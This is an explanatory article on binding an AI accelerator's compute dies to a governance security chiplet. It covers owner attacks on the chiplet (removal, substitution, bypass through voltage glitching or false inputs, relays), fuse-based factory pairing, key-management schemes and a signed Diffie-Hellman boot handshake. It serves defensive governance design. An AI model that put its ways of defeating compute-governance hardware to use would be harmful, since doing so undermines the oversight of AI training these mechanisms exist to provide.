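# Binding an AI accelerator's compute dies to its security chiplet against removal or replacement

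## Why a security chiplet must be tied to the compute dies

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, chiefly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of accelerators installed in data centres. Few firms can make accelerators, and they can't be copied like software, so researchers have proposed governing AI through them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such schemes, including verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used and a licence that the chip needs in order to compute.

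Something in the accelerator has to do the counting or check the licence. One option is a security chiplet, a small extra piece of silicon in the same package as the compute dies, which do the arithmetic. But the compute dies can work without the chiplet, and the accelerator's owner may want to remove it. Binding means any measure that makes the compute dies useless without the particular chiplet they left the factory with.

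### Inside the package

For most of the history of computing, a processor was a single die, one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Lithography machines cannot ordinarily print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers build bigger accelerators from several dies. The compute dies sit in the middle, next to stacks of thin memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters and intermediate results. Some designs also have an input/output die, which carries traffic to the host computer and to other accelerators. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four input/output dies, with eight memory stacks around them. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have no separate input/output die because their two large compute dies contain those circuits.

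The dies need far more wires between them than an ordinary circuit board can hold. An interposer, a thin layer of silicon or other material under the dies, carries this very fine wiring. Some packages use bridges instead, small pieces of silicon set under the edges of two neighbouring dies. Microbumps, solder joints some tens of micrometres wide, connect each die to the interposer or bridge, although some makers now join dies directly, copper to copper. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees gives data rates for an Nvidia H100, which moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory. It can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the server over the standard PCIe connection.

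A security chiplet would be one more die in this crowded package, with its own microbumps and its own wires to the compute dies. An attacker could not reach those wires with a soldering iron, but a well-equipped laboratory might. Because the wires lie outside the compute die, its designers have less control over what happens to the signals they carry.

Any scheme for checking what a device does also depends on a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. This is a piece of hardware, usually with a secret key and a short program that nobody can alter after manufacture. When the device starts, the root of trust performs secure boot: it verifies the maker's cryptographic signature on the firmware, the low-level code that operates the device, before that code runs. It can also perform attestation, which means signing a statement of which firmware is running so that a distant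 party can rely on the statement without trusting the owner. A security chiplet would contain a root of trust for the rules on the accelerator's use, and the compute die may well have another for its own firmware. Binding has to connect the two, because even a flawless root of trust on the chiplet cannot enforce those rules if the compute dies start up without it.

### Where the governance function can sit

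The proposal by Petrie and Aarne has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. The guarantee processor would issue signed certificates, so an AI developer could show that a training run stayed below some limit on computation without revealing anything else, including code or data. Changing the rules later would require approval from stakeholders named in advance, and the design would be open source so that rival parties could look for back doors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 repeated computing units on a Blackwell chip, which would take only about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

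A security chiplet is this guarantee processor on its own die. Petrie and Aarne also consider placing the processor elsewhere, and the table compares the main options. They do not treat the input/output die separately, so its entries follow from the anatomy above.

| Place | For an outside auditor | For an owner who wants to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the compute die | Difficult: a proprietary design surrounds it, though its own block could be open | Hardest: the signals stay inside a working die |
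| On an input/output die | Difficult: still part of the maker's proprietary silicon | Hard: the accelerator's outside traffic passes through this die, so a substitute must carry it too |
| On its own chiplet | Easiest inside the package: small, single-purpose, possible to publish in full | Exposed at its joints and wires, unless the compute dies depend on it |
| In the network controller | Fairly good: simpler than a central processor, and a third party can build it | Replaceable, and a job that fits within one rack's internal links need not cross it |
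| On a board module | Good: separate and easy to exchange for an open version | Easy to unplug, and its readings are easier to falsify because it is off the main data path |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another candidate because every leading accelerator needs it and few firms can make it, but current HBM stacks have little or no programmable logic.

Putting the guarantee processor on the compute die has clear physical advantages. Signals that never leave a die are much harder to alter, and a processor printed from the same mask as the arithmetic circuits is there from the start, so nobody can divert compute dies from the supply chain before it is added. Nvidia's GPUs already have suitable hardware. According to figures Petrie and Aarne cite, each contains between 10 and 40 small control processors, some of which run a system with full access to the rest of the GPU. But outsiders cannot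 inspect such a design, so under a treaty a rival government would have to take the manufacturer's word for what it does.

Adding built-in hardware also takes time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. A chiplet inside the package would probably face most of this delay, since it also requires the maker to redesign the product.

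A separate security chiplet gives suspicious parties a part they can examine. They could publish its design, pull random samples from the production line and scan them against the drawings. They could also have several manufacturers each make one and compare the outputs. The drawback is that the security and compute functions are no longer on a single die. Compute dies exist before anyone attaches a chiplet to them, and one stolen at that stage could become an ungoverned accelerator unless it is inert until paired. After assembly, the two dies communicate over wires that are outside both of them. Binding tries to restore some of the inseparability that a single die would have.

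The network controller and the board module also attract designers because someone other than the accelerator's maker can fit them, in some cases to machines already in service. Amazon, for example, substitutes its own network cards in systems built on Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. But someone else can also remove a part fitted this way, and Petrie and Aarne concede that retrofitted hardware may be easier to decouple from the accelerator. They would rely on the enclosure to prevent this.

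### Four ways to get rid of the guard

An owner who wants to use the accelerator without the security chiplet's restrictions could try to remove the chiplet from the circuit, either by lifting it off the package or by cutting its connections. If nothing in the compute die requires a response from the chiplet, the accelerator will still start after the chiplet is removed, even if the owner's licence has lapsed.

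A replacement security chiplet might be an imitation that approves every request, or a genuine chiplet from another accelerator with years left on its licence. A compute die that checks only that the chiplet is genuine would accept the second kind, so the compute die needs a permanent record of which chiplet is its own.

In a bypass attack, the genuine chiplet stays in place but its decisions no longer have any effect. If the chiplet sends its decision to the compute die as a voltage on a single wire, an attacker who controls that wire can ignore the chiplet. An attacker can also feed the chiplet false inputs. For example, a chiplet that counts operations using a signal from outside its own die will undercount if someone tampers with that signal. The checks themselves can also be made to fail through voltage glitching, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a brief disturbance of the power supply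 during secure boot that causes an unprotected device to accept firmware without a valid signature.

In a relay attack, the attacker answers challenges with genuine replies from a chiplet elsewhere. An owner with one licensed accelerator and fifty unlicensed ones might forward every challenge from the fifty to the licensed chiplet and send its replies back. Pairing each compute die with one chiplet prevents this, but the owner could still keep the paired chiplet in an approved building and run its compute dies in another. Because the replies are authentic, checking them cryptographically would not detect the relay, so the defender has to look for some other sign, such as delay.

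### When the owner is the attacker

Most tamper-resistant chips protect a secret for their owner. A bank's cryptographic module, for example, holds keys that the bank wants to keep from thieves. If the module erases its keys when a thief drills into it, the bank loses the module but the thief doesn't get the keys.

Almost all of this changes with a governance chiplet. The attacker may be the owner, who has lawful possession of the hardware, no deadline, and spare units to practise on. There may also be nothing to steal, because the owner wants to use the accelerator for computation. A chiplet that erases its keys at the first sign of tampering therefore disables only itself, unless the compute dies stop working too. Secrets still matter, because the chiplet proves its identity with a key, but the attacker would want that key only as a way to get a working accelerator.

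The defender's advantage is the number of devices an attacker must modify. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing data may require compromising only one device, whereas escaping a licence may require modifying thousands or even millions. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. If modifying one accelerator took a specialist a week, a cluster of DeepSeek's size would take about forty years of one person's labour, not counting the packages ruined in the process. A large state could manage that, but many companies would find it easier to comply with the licence.

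This arithmetic fails if the attacker finds a class break, an attack that, once worked out, can be repeated on every unit at almost no further cost. A firmware flaw or a key shared by many chiplets can make one possible. A defender can therefore tolerate losing a single accelerator to a determined laboratory, provided that the first successful attack doesn't make the second much less expensive.

### Covert and overt adversaries

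How strong the binding must be depends on whether the accelerator's owner is willing to be caught tampering with it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will break a rule only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who abandon it openly. A company under domestic regulation is normally covert, so it could tell only a few trusted employees and report only a limited number of accelerators as lost without making an inspector suspicious. Secrecy doesn't always keep the group small, though. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the binding, and a state that renounces the treaty could assign thousands.

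Detection is enough against a covert adversary, who needs to keep any tampering secret. Inspectors could use seals and cameras, as they do for nuclear materials, or have each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" message. Removing the chiplet would stop the messages and prompt a visit. Detection doesn't help against an overt adversary, whose tampering is already known, so the hardware itself has to prevent later use.

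Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that senses intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator. It could do so with capacitors that discharge into critical circuits, thousands or millions of antifuses (one-way electrical switches) spread through the chip, or, more experimentally, a reactive material that burns out key components. Each of these depends on a sensor that detects the intrusion in time, and on a battery if the owner has cut the power. Binding achieves the same end without having to detect the intrusion, because an unpaired compute die is off by default and turning it on is difficult.

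There is good reason to want both. O'Gara and colleagues write that protection against tampering may have to withstand even states. Petrie and Aarne think that such attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and they find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost an attacker to defeat. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for one Blackwell B200, through the same barrier that blocks the attacker's tools.

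### Products and law in late 2026

No accelerator maker appears to have sold a separate governance die. Petrie and Aarne described one in 2025 as an addition to future accelerators, and the flexHEG prototype they mention measures power from outside the accelerator.

Products on sale already contain pieces of the idea. Nvidia's GPUs have hardware keys that can sign a record of the software loaded on them. Amazon's Nitro system uses its network cards, which are separate from the compute die, as a hardware boundary between customers' virtual machines. The Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in board, handles server management and security functions, and the NVL72 uses a slightly smaller variant. These parts serve the data centre's operator, so their designers had little reason to consider what would happen if the operator wanted to remove them, which is the main concern for a governance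 chiplet.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the US Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling advanced AI chips to China, which was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to join the package.

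Even if Congress passes it, the act seems unlikely to require a security chiplet. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered one version of the text for the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. The definition is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits and attestations by a trustworthy company, neither of which requires changing the chip. The amendment would not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The Secretary would therefore not have to require a die that withholds computation from an unlicensed owner. The final wording may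 differ.

Industry has resisted even the milder duties. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). One provision of Huizenga's text is relevant to binding. It would require the Secretary, two years after enactment and annually for the next three years, to assess possible stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent tampering, and to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale.

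## Recording the pairing in both dies at assembly

A maker that adds a security chiplet would have to bind it to the compute dies in the factory, because after that only the owner has the hardware. There the maker can write a permanent pairing record into each die, naming the particular partner that the die may work with. Whenever the accelerator starts, each die checks the other against its record through a challenge-response exchange, which the next section describes. No public specification appears to cover this exact pairing, but two open root-of-trust designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, include detailed instructions for giving a single chip its identity, and most of those steps also apply here.

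### A genuine chiplet and the right chiplet

The simplest design would rely on certificates. Each chiplet would have a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker would sign a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its chiplets. Every compute die could then carry the same data, the maker's public key, and accept any chiplet with a valid certificate, so nobody would have to write anything unique into each die.

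Checking the chiplet's certificate keeps out imitations but not a genuine chiplet taken from another accelerator, because that chiplet's certificate is also valid. Adding a serial number to the certificate doesn't help by itself, because the compute die has nothing to compare it with. The compute die needs its own record that identifies one specific chiplet.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, an article promoting Rambus security products, distinguishes between having an identity and being trusted on a given platform. An earlier article in the series, *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, lists what the platform would check: a die's vendor, model, version and stage of life. A chiplet taken from an identical accelerator could pass all of these checks. They suit a buyer worried about counterfeits, but a governance scheme must also guard against genuine chiplets installed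 in the wrong accelerator.

Before anyone writes a permanent record, the pairing equipment should still use certificates to check that both dies are genuine. Otherwise, it could permanently tie a good compute die to a counterfeit chiplet. *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, warns that the company assembling a package usually can't check this by inspection. It doesn't have the layout or test patterns of dies bought from other companies, and no independent body certifies those dies.

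### From wafer test to a locked package

The pairing record goes into one-time-programmable memory, a bank of fuses on the die. Each bit starts at 0, and programming permanently changes it to 1. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* both describe writing this memory over several stages of manufacture.

The process begins at wafer test, before the fab cuts the wafer into dies. The tester sends each die a token, a long password that unlocks its test functions, and checks the circuits. It then writes an identifier into the fuses, adds the tokens that later stages will need, and can lock the die for shipping to the packaging plant. The die has no long-term keys yet. OpenTitan's threat model assumes that neither the fab nor the packaging company can keep such keys secret.

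Each die then needs a private key, and the safest place to generate it is on the die itself. A circuit samples electrical noise to produce random bits, which the die turns into a secret that only its own hardware can read. The die exports the public key but never the private key. OpenTitan also lets a factory server generate the secret and send it to the die in encrypted form, but this exposes the secret to a second machine.

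Generating the keys before assembly conflicts with testing. Test functions let a tester shift a chip's internal contents, including secrets, out through its pins. OpenTitan's hardware therefore blocks the storage of certain root secrets while those functions are enabled. Yet the packaging plant wants them enabled again after assembly to check the new connections. The maker could limit that later test to routines the die runs on itself, or it could generate the keys only after testing ends and track the die through assembly by its identifier alone. OpenTitan does the latter, while CHIPS Alliance leaves the choice of stage to the chip maker. Generating keys early helps with binding because a die with a key can prove on arrival that it is the die that left the fab, whereas anyone can copy an identifier.

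The packaging plant attaches the dies to their interposer or bridges and runs the final test. Pairing should wait until the package passes, because a permanent record written into a package with a bad joint would tie good dies to bad ones.

A trusted station on the factory floor then handles the exchange of public keys. In OpenTitan's design, this is a local server attached to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses keys without releasing them. Each die sends its identifier and public key with a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The station recomputes the tag and stops if it differs. An eavesdropper gains nothing because the public keys aren't secret, but an attacker who substituted their own public key would permanently pair a compute die with whatever device held the matching private key, which could be an imitation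 of the chiplet.

This protection assumes, as OpenTitan states, that the fab and the packaging company don't collude to defeat the die's authentication. That assumption seems reasonable for a company buying from two commercial suppliers. But a state that controls both plants could have them collude, so a treaty would need inspectors at the station or some independent check on its output.

Once the station's checks pass, the compute die burns a hash of the chiplet's public key into its fuses, and the chiplet does the same with the compute die's key. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. Caliptra uses 48-byte hashes for the keys it stores this way, with a small extra field for the key type. Storing the hash instead of the full key saves fuses, since the partner can send its full public key at every start and the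 die can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash.

The next step is to lock the record. Both designs divide the fuse memory into partitions, each with room for a digest, which is a checksum of the partition's contents. Writing the digest locks the partition, and the memory's controller then blocks further changes. The station should read the record back before locking, because any mistake would then be permanent. Finally, the tester moves the die into its production state, which disables the test functions.

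The last step is to log the pairing. OpenTitan's station sends each device's certificate to a registry, and holds the messages if the network fails. A pairing log would also record which dies share a package and the hash written into each. An inspector could use it to compare a suspicious accelerator with its factory entry, or to notice that a station had written 10,500 pairs in a month when the plant shipped 10,000 packages. If the pairing uses public keys, the log contains nothing that would help an attacker imitate a die, so several parties can hold copies.

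### Dies that leave the fab disabled

None of this helps if a compute die works before it reaches the station. Dies could be stolen on the way to the packaging plant, or the fab could make extra wafers and sell the dies. Overproduction is an old problem, and defences against it already exist. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, mentions security chips that firms use to stop contract manufacturers from running a "third shift" and selling the surplus on the grey market.

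The remedy is to make the compute die inert by default, so that it will not run while its pairing record is empty. Edwards (2021), in *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation*, reports a proposal of this kind by Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida. Each die would stay locked until it had verified its surroundings. A remotely supervised security module in the fab would control testing, so that the fab could not make extra parts unnoticed. Each die would also contain an odometer recording whether it had run before and for how long, so that a buyer could recognise a die salvaged from an old package.

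OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* gives a working model. A die fresh from the fab is in a state called RAW, in which it can only accept a token that unlocks testing. The locked state for transport works the same way. The tokens are 128 bits long, and OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* allows at most 24 attempted state changes, successful or not, over the die's life. The die counts each attempt before it checks the token, so a thief can't get an attempt back by cutting the power after a wrong guess.

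A compute die could not use this scheme unchanged. The token that opens a RAW die is built into the circuit and is the same for every die of the design, so one leak at the fab exposes every unopened die. Tokens for the later stages can and should differ from die to die. OpenTitan's processor also runs code normally while testing is open. That does little harm in a small security chip, but a compute die that did the same would be a usable accelerator for anyone with the token. Its test mode would have to exercise the arithmetic circuits without letting anyone run an AI model on them, perhaps by keeping the connections to memory disabled. A later section covers how to hold a die in this condition.

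The debugging mode for faulty returns could also let a compute die escape the binding, because an OpenTitan die in this mode loses its old keys but regains its full functions. OpenTitan offers an alternative production state in which no token can return the die to debugging. Compute dies should probably use that state, even though it would make faults harder to diagnose.

A die that fails wafer test because of a few bad units may still be capable of much useful computation. OpenTitan and Caliptra both have a scrap state that permanently disables a die, and the maker can trigger it without a token. A plant should put every reject into this state before the wafer leaves the building.

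### Fuse bits that change only one way

An attacker who can reach the programming circuit of a one-time-programmable memory can still change zeros to ones after the maker has programmed it. How much this helps the attacker depends on what the maker stored.

Suppose the pairing record were only the chiplet's 32-bit serial number, with sixteen ones and sixteen zeros. An attacker could burn more fuses to turn it into any number that keeps those sixteen ones. The chance that a random serial number has ones in all those positions is 1/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, so a large owner or a trader in salvaged chiplets might well find a match. A 48-byte hash has 384 bits, typically about 192 of them ones, so the chance that another key's hash would fit is about 1/2¹⁹², too small for an attacker to find a match by searching.

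Empty space in the record is a more practical danger. Caliptra's fuse map has sixteen slots for hashes of the vendor's keys, and a field that marks which are valid, so that a maker can replace a compromised key later. If a compute die had spare slots for partners, an attacker could add the hash of their own key without changing the original. A single bit that turns off a protection is a similar danger. Caliptra's map includes a field that disables its protection against old firmware. If the compute die had a field like that for binding, an attacker would only need to change one bit, so the die should not have one, or the factory should lock it in the safe position.

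To detect changes of this kind, the die stores each record with its complement, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. It then checks that each bit and its complement read 01 or 10. A pair that reads 00 has never been written. Burning the remaining fuse in a valid pair gives 11, which no valid record contains, and the attacker cannot repair it because that would require changing a 1 back to a 0. Storing the complement takes the total from 48 bytes of fuses to 96.

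A lock bit blocks changes before they happen by making the controller reject further writes, and because the lock is itself a fuse, no one can reset it. It also prevents writes to the spare slots, which a complement would not do if an attacker could write a new hash along with its correct complement. The complement detects changes made to the fuses without going through the controller, so a careful design would use both.

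OpenTitan applies a stronger version of the idea to the fuses that hold a die's lifecycle stage. Each stage is a pattern of twenty 16-bit words. Each word can take only six values, in a fixed order from blank to full, and each value keeps all the 1 bits of the previous one. The die can move forward through the permitted patterns, and it treats any other pattern as invalid and shuts down. Attackers may also disturb the die's reading of the fuses instead of changing the fuses themselves. The controller therefore reads the fuses three times, the second time in ascending order of address and the third in descending order, and compares the results. An attacker gains nothing by forcing a reading of all zeros, because all zeros is the disabled RAW state.

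An attacker can still ruin a die by burning fuses at random. Owners who fear sabotage would worry about this, but it does not help an owner get free computation.

### Three ways to set up the keys

The sequence above used public keys, but a maker could instead give the two dies a shared secret. The station would generate a different random 256-bit key for each package and write it into both dies. Each die would then authenticate itself to the other by computing message authentication codes with that key. The circuits are simple, but an attacker can target whichever die protects the key less well.

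A second scheme computes the shared keys from a master secret. For package *i* the formula could be

K*ᵢ* = HMAC-SHA256(M, ID_compute,*ᵢ* ∥ ID_chiplet,*ᵢ*)

where M is the master secret, the two IDs are the identifiers of the dies, and ∥ means that one follows the other. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that mixes a secret key with other data, and nobody can work backwards from the result to the key. OP-TEE's *Secure storage*, the manual for an open-source secure operating system used in phones and other devices, derives a storage key in much the same way, from a hardware key, the chip's identifier and a fixed string. The attraction for a manufacturer is that it needs no database of keys, since anyone with M can recompute any of them. That is also the weakness. OP-TEE warns that on some platforms its software can't obtain the hardware key and uses a constant instead, and the protection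 against copying the storage to another device then disappears.

In a public-key scheme, each die stores one private key and the hash of its partner's public key. The table shows what an attacker would gain by obtaining each secret.

| What the attacker extracts | What it opens |
|---|---|
| A random shared key, from either die | One package: the attacker can imitate the chiplet to its compute die |
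| A derived key, from either die | One package, as above |
| The master secret, from the factory | Every package with keys derived from it |
| The master secret, from a chiplet that stores a copy | Every such package, for the cost of opening one chiplet |
| The chiplet's private key | One package |
| The compute die's private key | Only an imitation of the compute die, which could deceive the chiplet but would not start the real die |
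| The fused hash | Nothing, because it isn't secret |
| The station's certificate-signing key | Fake "genuine" dies at pairing; packages already locked stay as they are |

A master secret stored in every chiplet is the one arrangement to rule out entirely. It would conveniently let any chiplet derive the key for any compute die, but extracting it from one chiplet would then compromise them all, which is the class break that binding is supposed to prevent. Keeping the master secret only in the factory is better, though a single leak would still defeat the whole scheme.

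Public keys look like the best choice for an accelerator. The most important secret is in the chiplet, a small die that the maker can harden, and a compute die full of arithmetic circuits does not have to guard anything that would unlock it. Checking signatures also takes very few transistors. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking blocks inside a single accelerator chip, and estimates that a block with a compact signature checker needs about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

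Petrie recommends building the licensing authority's public key into the circuit instead of writing it into fuses afterwards, because someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. The same objection applies to pairing records, but they cannot be built into the circuit. The same mask prints every compute die, so anything built in is identical in all of them, and a pairing record has to differ from die to die. The risk of writing a wrong record therefore remains, and the station, the lock and the log have to limit it.

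A large quantum computer could also forge the elliptic-curve signatures in common use today. Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use shared secret keys, which quantum computers threaten much less. Caliptra gives each chip a second identity based on ML-DSA-87, a signature method designed to resist quantum attack. ML-DSA-87 signatures take 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve kind. A pairing record could include a hash for each identity, and the die checking it could require its partner to prove both.

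### Several compute dies and one chiplet

For a package with eight compute dies, such as AMD's MI300X, the direct extension gives each compute die the hash of the chiplet's public key and gives the chiplet a list of the hashes of the eight dies' public keys. The list takes 384 bytes, or 768 with complements, and the latter is the space Caliptra already sets aside for its sixteen vendor hashes. The chiplet could save fuses by storing a single hash of all eight public keys in a fixed order. The keys could then sit in ordinary memory, since any change to them would change the hash. But the chiplet would need all eight keys before it could check any one die.

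The records in the compute dies contribute most to the binding, because they stop each die from running under another chiplet. A chiplet that measures computation uses its list to determine how many dies it should monitor. Without the list, an owner might connect two dies to it while running six others elsewhere. In the Rambus articles, a main security chiplet determines which subordinate dies to accept. Binding also requires the subordinate dies to reject every main chiplet except their own.

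Every compute die should check the chiplet itself. Having one die perform the check and pass the result to the others would be simpler, but an attacker who defeated that die would defeat the check for all eight. For the same reason, a package with shared keys should have a separate key for each compute die. If all nine dies held the same key, an attacker could look for it in any of them.

In a package like the MI300X, the chiplet may have no direct wires to some of the compute dies, so messages would have to cross an input/output die. This does no harm as long as the input/output die has none of the keys, because it can then block or delay messages but cannot forge them.

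### Fingerprint sensors and flash memory

Two consumer technologies already pair components in the factory. Apple's Touch ID reads fingerprints with a sensor and compares them inside the Secure Enclave, a protected processor that holds the stored fingerprint data. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, each built-in sensor and its Secure Enclave share a random key that is written at the factory and differs for each pair. At the start of a session, both sides contribute random values to a temporary key, which encrypts and authenticates the fingerprint data. The phone's main processor passes this data along but cannot read it.

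This prevents malicious software on the main processor from copying or forging a scan. It also means that even a genuine sensor from another phone is not an equivalent part. The iPhone Wiki's *Touch ID* also notes that each sensor is uniquely tied to its device. But the phone does not depend on the sensor. Apple requires the passcode after every restart anyway, so an owner who removes the sensor can still use the phone, though less conveniently. A compute die built on that model would keep computing without its chiplet.

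Apple relaxed the arrangement for keyboards with a fingerprint sensor, which people buy separately from the computer. Its documentation, as quoted by 9to5Mac, describes a factory key between the sensor and a security block inside the keyboard, and a separate pairing between that block and a Mac. The second pairing suits a customer who wants to use a new keyboard, but in a governance scheme, an owner who could make new pairings could also undo the binding.

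Flash memory is a closer parallel, because phones rely on it for protection against whoever is holding them. Many storage chips contain a replay-protected memory block, a small area for data such as the current software version or the number of wrong passwords. Its 256-bit key can be written only once, and according to Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*, no command can read or erase it. The manufacturer programs the same key into the phone and its storage chip before shipping (Fukami, Buurke and Geradts, 2024, *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation*). For each write to the block, the phone uses the key to compute an authentication code over the data and a counter of earlier writes, and sends the code with the write. The storage chip refuses the write if the code or the counter is wrong. According to the SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block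 (RPMB)*, a shared secret of this kind suits products that use specific cards with specific hosts.

The protection stopped a forensic laboratory for a while. Fukami and colleagues accidentally triggered the data wipe on a Blackphone 2, a phone sold for its security, and restoring a backup did not undo the wipe. The wipe had advanced a counter in the protected block, so the phone rejected the older data in the backup.

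The key can be exposed while it is being programmed. The Blackphone's processor computes the same key every time from fixed values and a hardware secret, so an attacker might have fitted a blank storage chip and watched the phone send it the key. A fuse in the processor records that programming has already happened, probably to prevent this. OP-TEE's manual warns of the same danger, because the software's automatic programming option sends the key unencrypted through the less trusted side of the system. The manual adds that using a special software version only in the factory isn't a complete answer, because an attacker who recovered that version from one device could use it against the others. A pairing station creates the same risk if dies in the field still accept its commands, so the locks must prevent this.

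Fukami and colleagues recovered the key from the storage chip, which protected it less well than the processor did, and used it to restore the wiped phone. In *Keyless Entry*, Fukami and Buurke (2024) overwrote protected data on two storage chips without knowing the key, by inducing faults in the check. Neither result was a remote attack on all phones at once, but each needed only one of the paired chips to be weak. A compute die that only compared two numbers would be open to the same kind of fault. Stronger designs make the die depend on the chiplet for something it needs to function.

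A flaw in the protocol itself was more widespread because it did not depend on any particular chip. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020) disclosed that the standard did not guarantee that write requests and responses were fresh. An attacker between the phone's processor and its storage could therefore block or replay messages and change the protected data without the processor detecting it. Intel, Google, Samsung and Nvidia all assigned their own vulnerability numbers to the flaw. The pairing was intact on every affected device, with the right key in both chips, but an attacker could still replay old messages that had been authenticated with that key.

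## Mutual authentication at boot

A pairing record alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying old messages, so each time the accelerator starts, each die must answer an unpredictable challenge to prove that it currently has its key. A Diffie-Hellman key agreement that both sides sign is a standard way to do this and needs only four messages.

### One exchange, message by message

Each die has a private key and, in its fuses, the hash of its partner's public key. Call the compute die's public key P_C and the chiplet's P_S. At every start, each die also generates two new values. One is a nonce, N_C or N_S, a random number of 32 bytes that the die uses once. The other is its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret over a wire that other people can read. The compute die picks a secret number x and sends X = gˣ mod p, where g and p are public constants.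 The chiplet picks y and sends Y = gʸ mod p. Both can then compute

Z = Yˣ = Xʸ = gˣʸ mod p

but an eavesdropper who has only X and Y cannot feasibly do so. Most real designs use an elliptic-curve version of this step, which needs shorter numbers.

| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute die | P_C, N_C, X |
| 2 | Chiplet | P_S, N_S, Y, signature σ_S |
| 3 | Compute die | Signature σ_C, tag t_C |
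| 4 | Chiplet | Tag t_S |

Let T be the six public values in a fixed order, T = P_C ∥ P_S ∥ N_C ∥ N_S ∥ X ∥ Y. The signatures, the session key K and the tags are then

σ_S = Sign(chiplet's private key, "chiplet" ∥ T)

σ_C = Sign(compute die's private key, "compute" ∥ T)

K = HMAC(Z, T)

t_C = HMAC(K, "compute") and t_S = HMAC(K, "chiplet")

When message 2 arrives, the compute die hashes P_S and compares the result with its pairing record. If they match, it uses P_S to verify σ_S. The chiplet checks P_C against its own record, verifies σ_C and t_C when message 3 arrives, and sends message 4 only if all three checks pass. The compute die does not proceed until it receives a correct t_S.

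### Which attack each field stops

Detecting a replacement chiplet requires both the pairing record and the signature. A genuine chiplet from another accelerator can sign T, but the hash of its public key doesn't match the value in the fuses. An imitation can send the right P_S, which isn't secret, but it cannot produce σ_S.

The nonces prevent replay. Suppose an owner records message 2, later removes the chiplet, and replays the recording. The compute die will have generated a new N_C, so the recorded signature covers the wrong T. X is normally new as well, but the nonce is still needed because some devices reuse their Diffie-Hellman values to save time.

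This protection depends on the quality of the die's random number generator. If an attacker could force the generator to repeat itself, perhaps by disturbing its power supply, N_C and X would both repeat, and a recording of messages 2 and 4 would pass every check. A counter would be cheaper to build, but an owner could predict its next thousand values, send them to the genuine chiplet in advance, and record the answers.

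The labels "chiplet" and "compute" prevent reflection, in which an attacker returns a die's own message to it. Both dies hold K, so without the labels, t_C and t_S would be identical. An attacker who disconnected the chiplet after message 2 could then send the compute die's tag back as message 4. The danger is greater in a design that uses only a shared secret key, because every proof in the exchange is made with a key that both dies hold.

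Identity substitution is a problem for packages with several compute dies, since all of them hold the hash of the same chiplet's key. If the signatures covered only the nonces and the Diffie-Hellman values, an owner could send die 2's challenge to the chiplet with die 1's public key. Die 2 would receive a valid signature on its own nonce, while a chiplet that meters computation would have opened an account for die 1. With both public keys inside T, the signature covers die 1's key, so die 2 rejects it. Message 4 is a second defence, because the chiplet won't send it without a signature from die 1.

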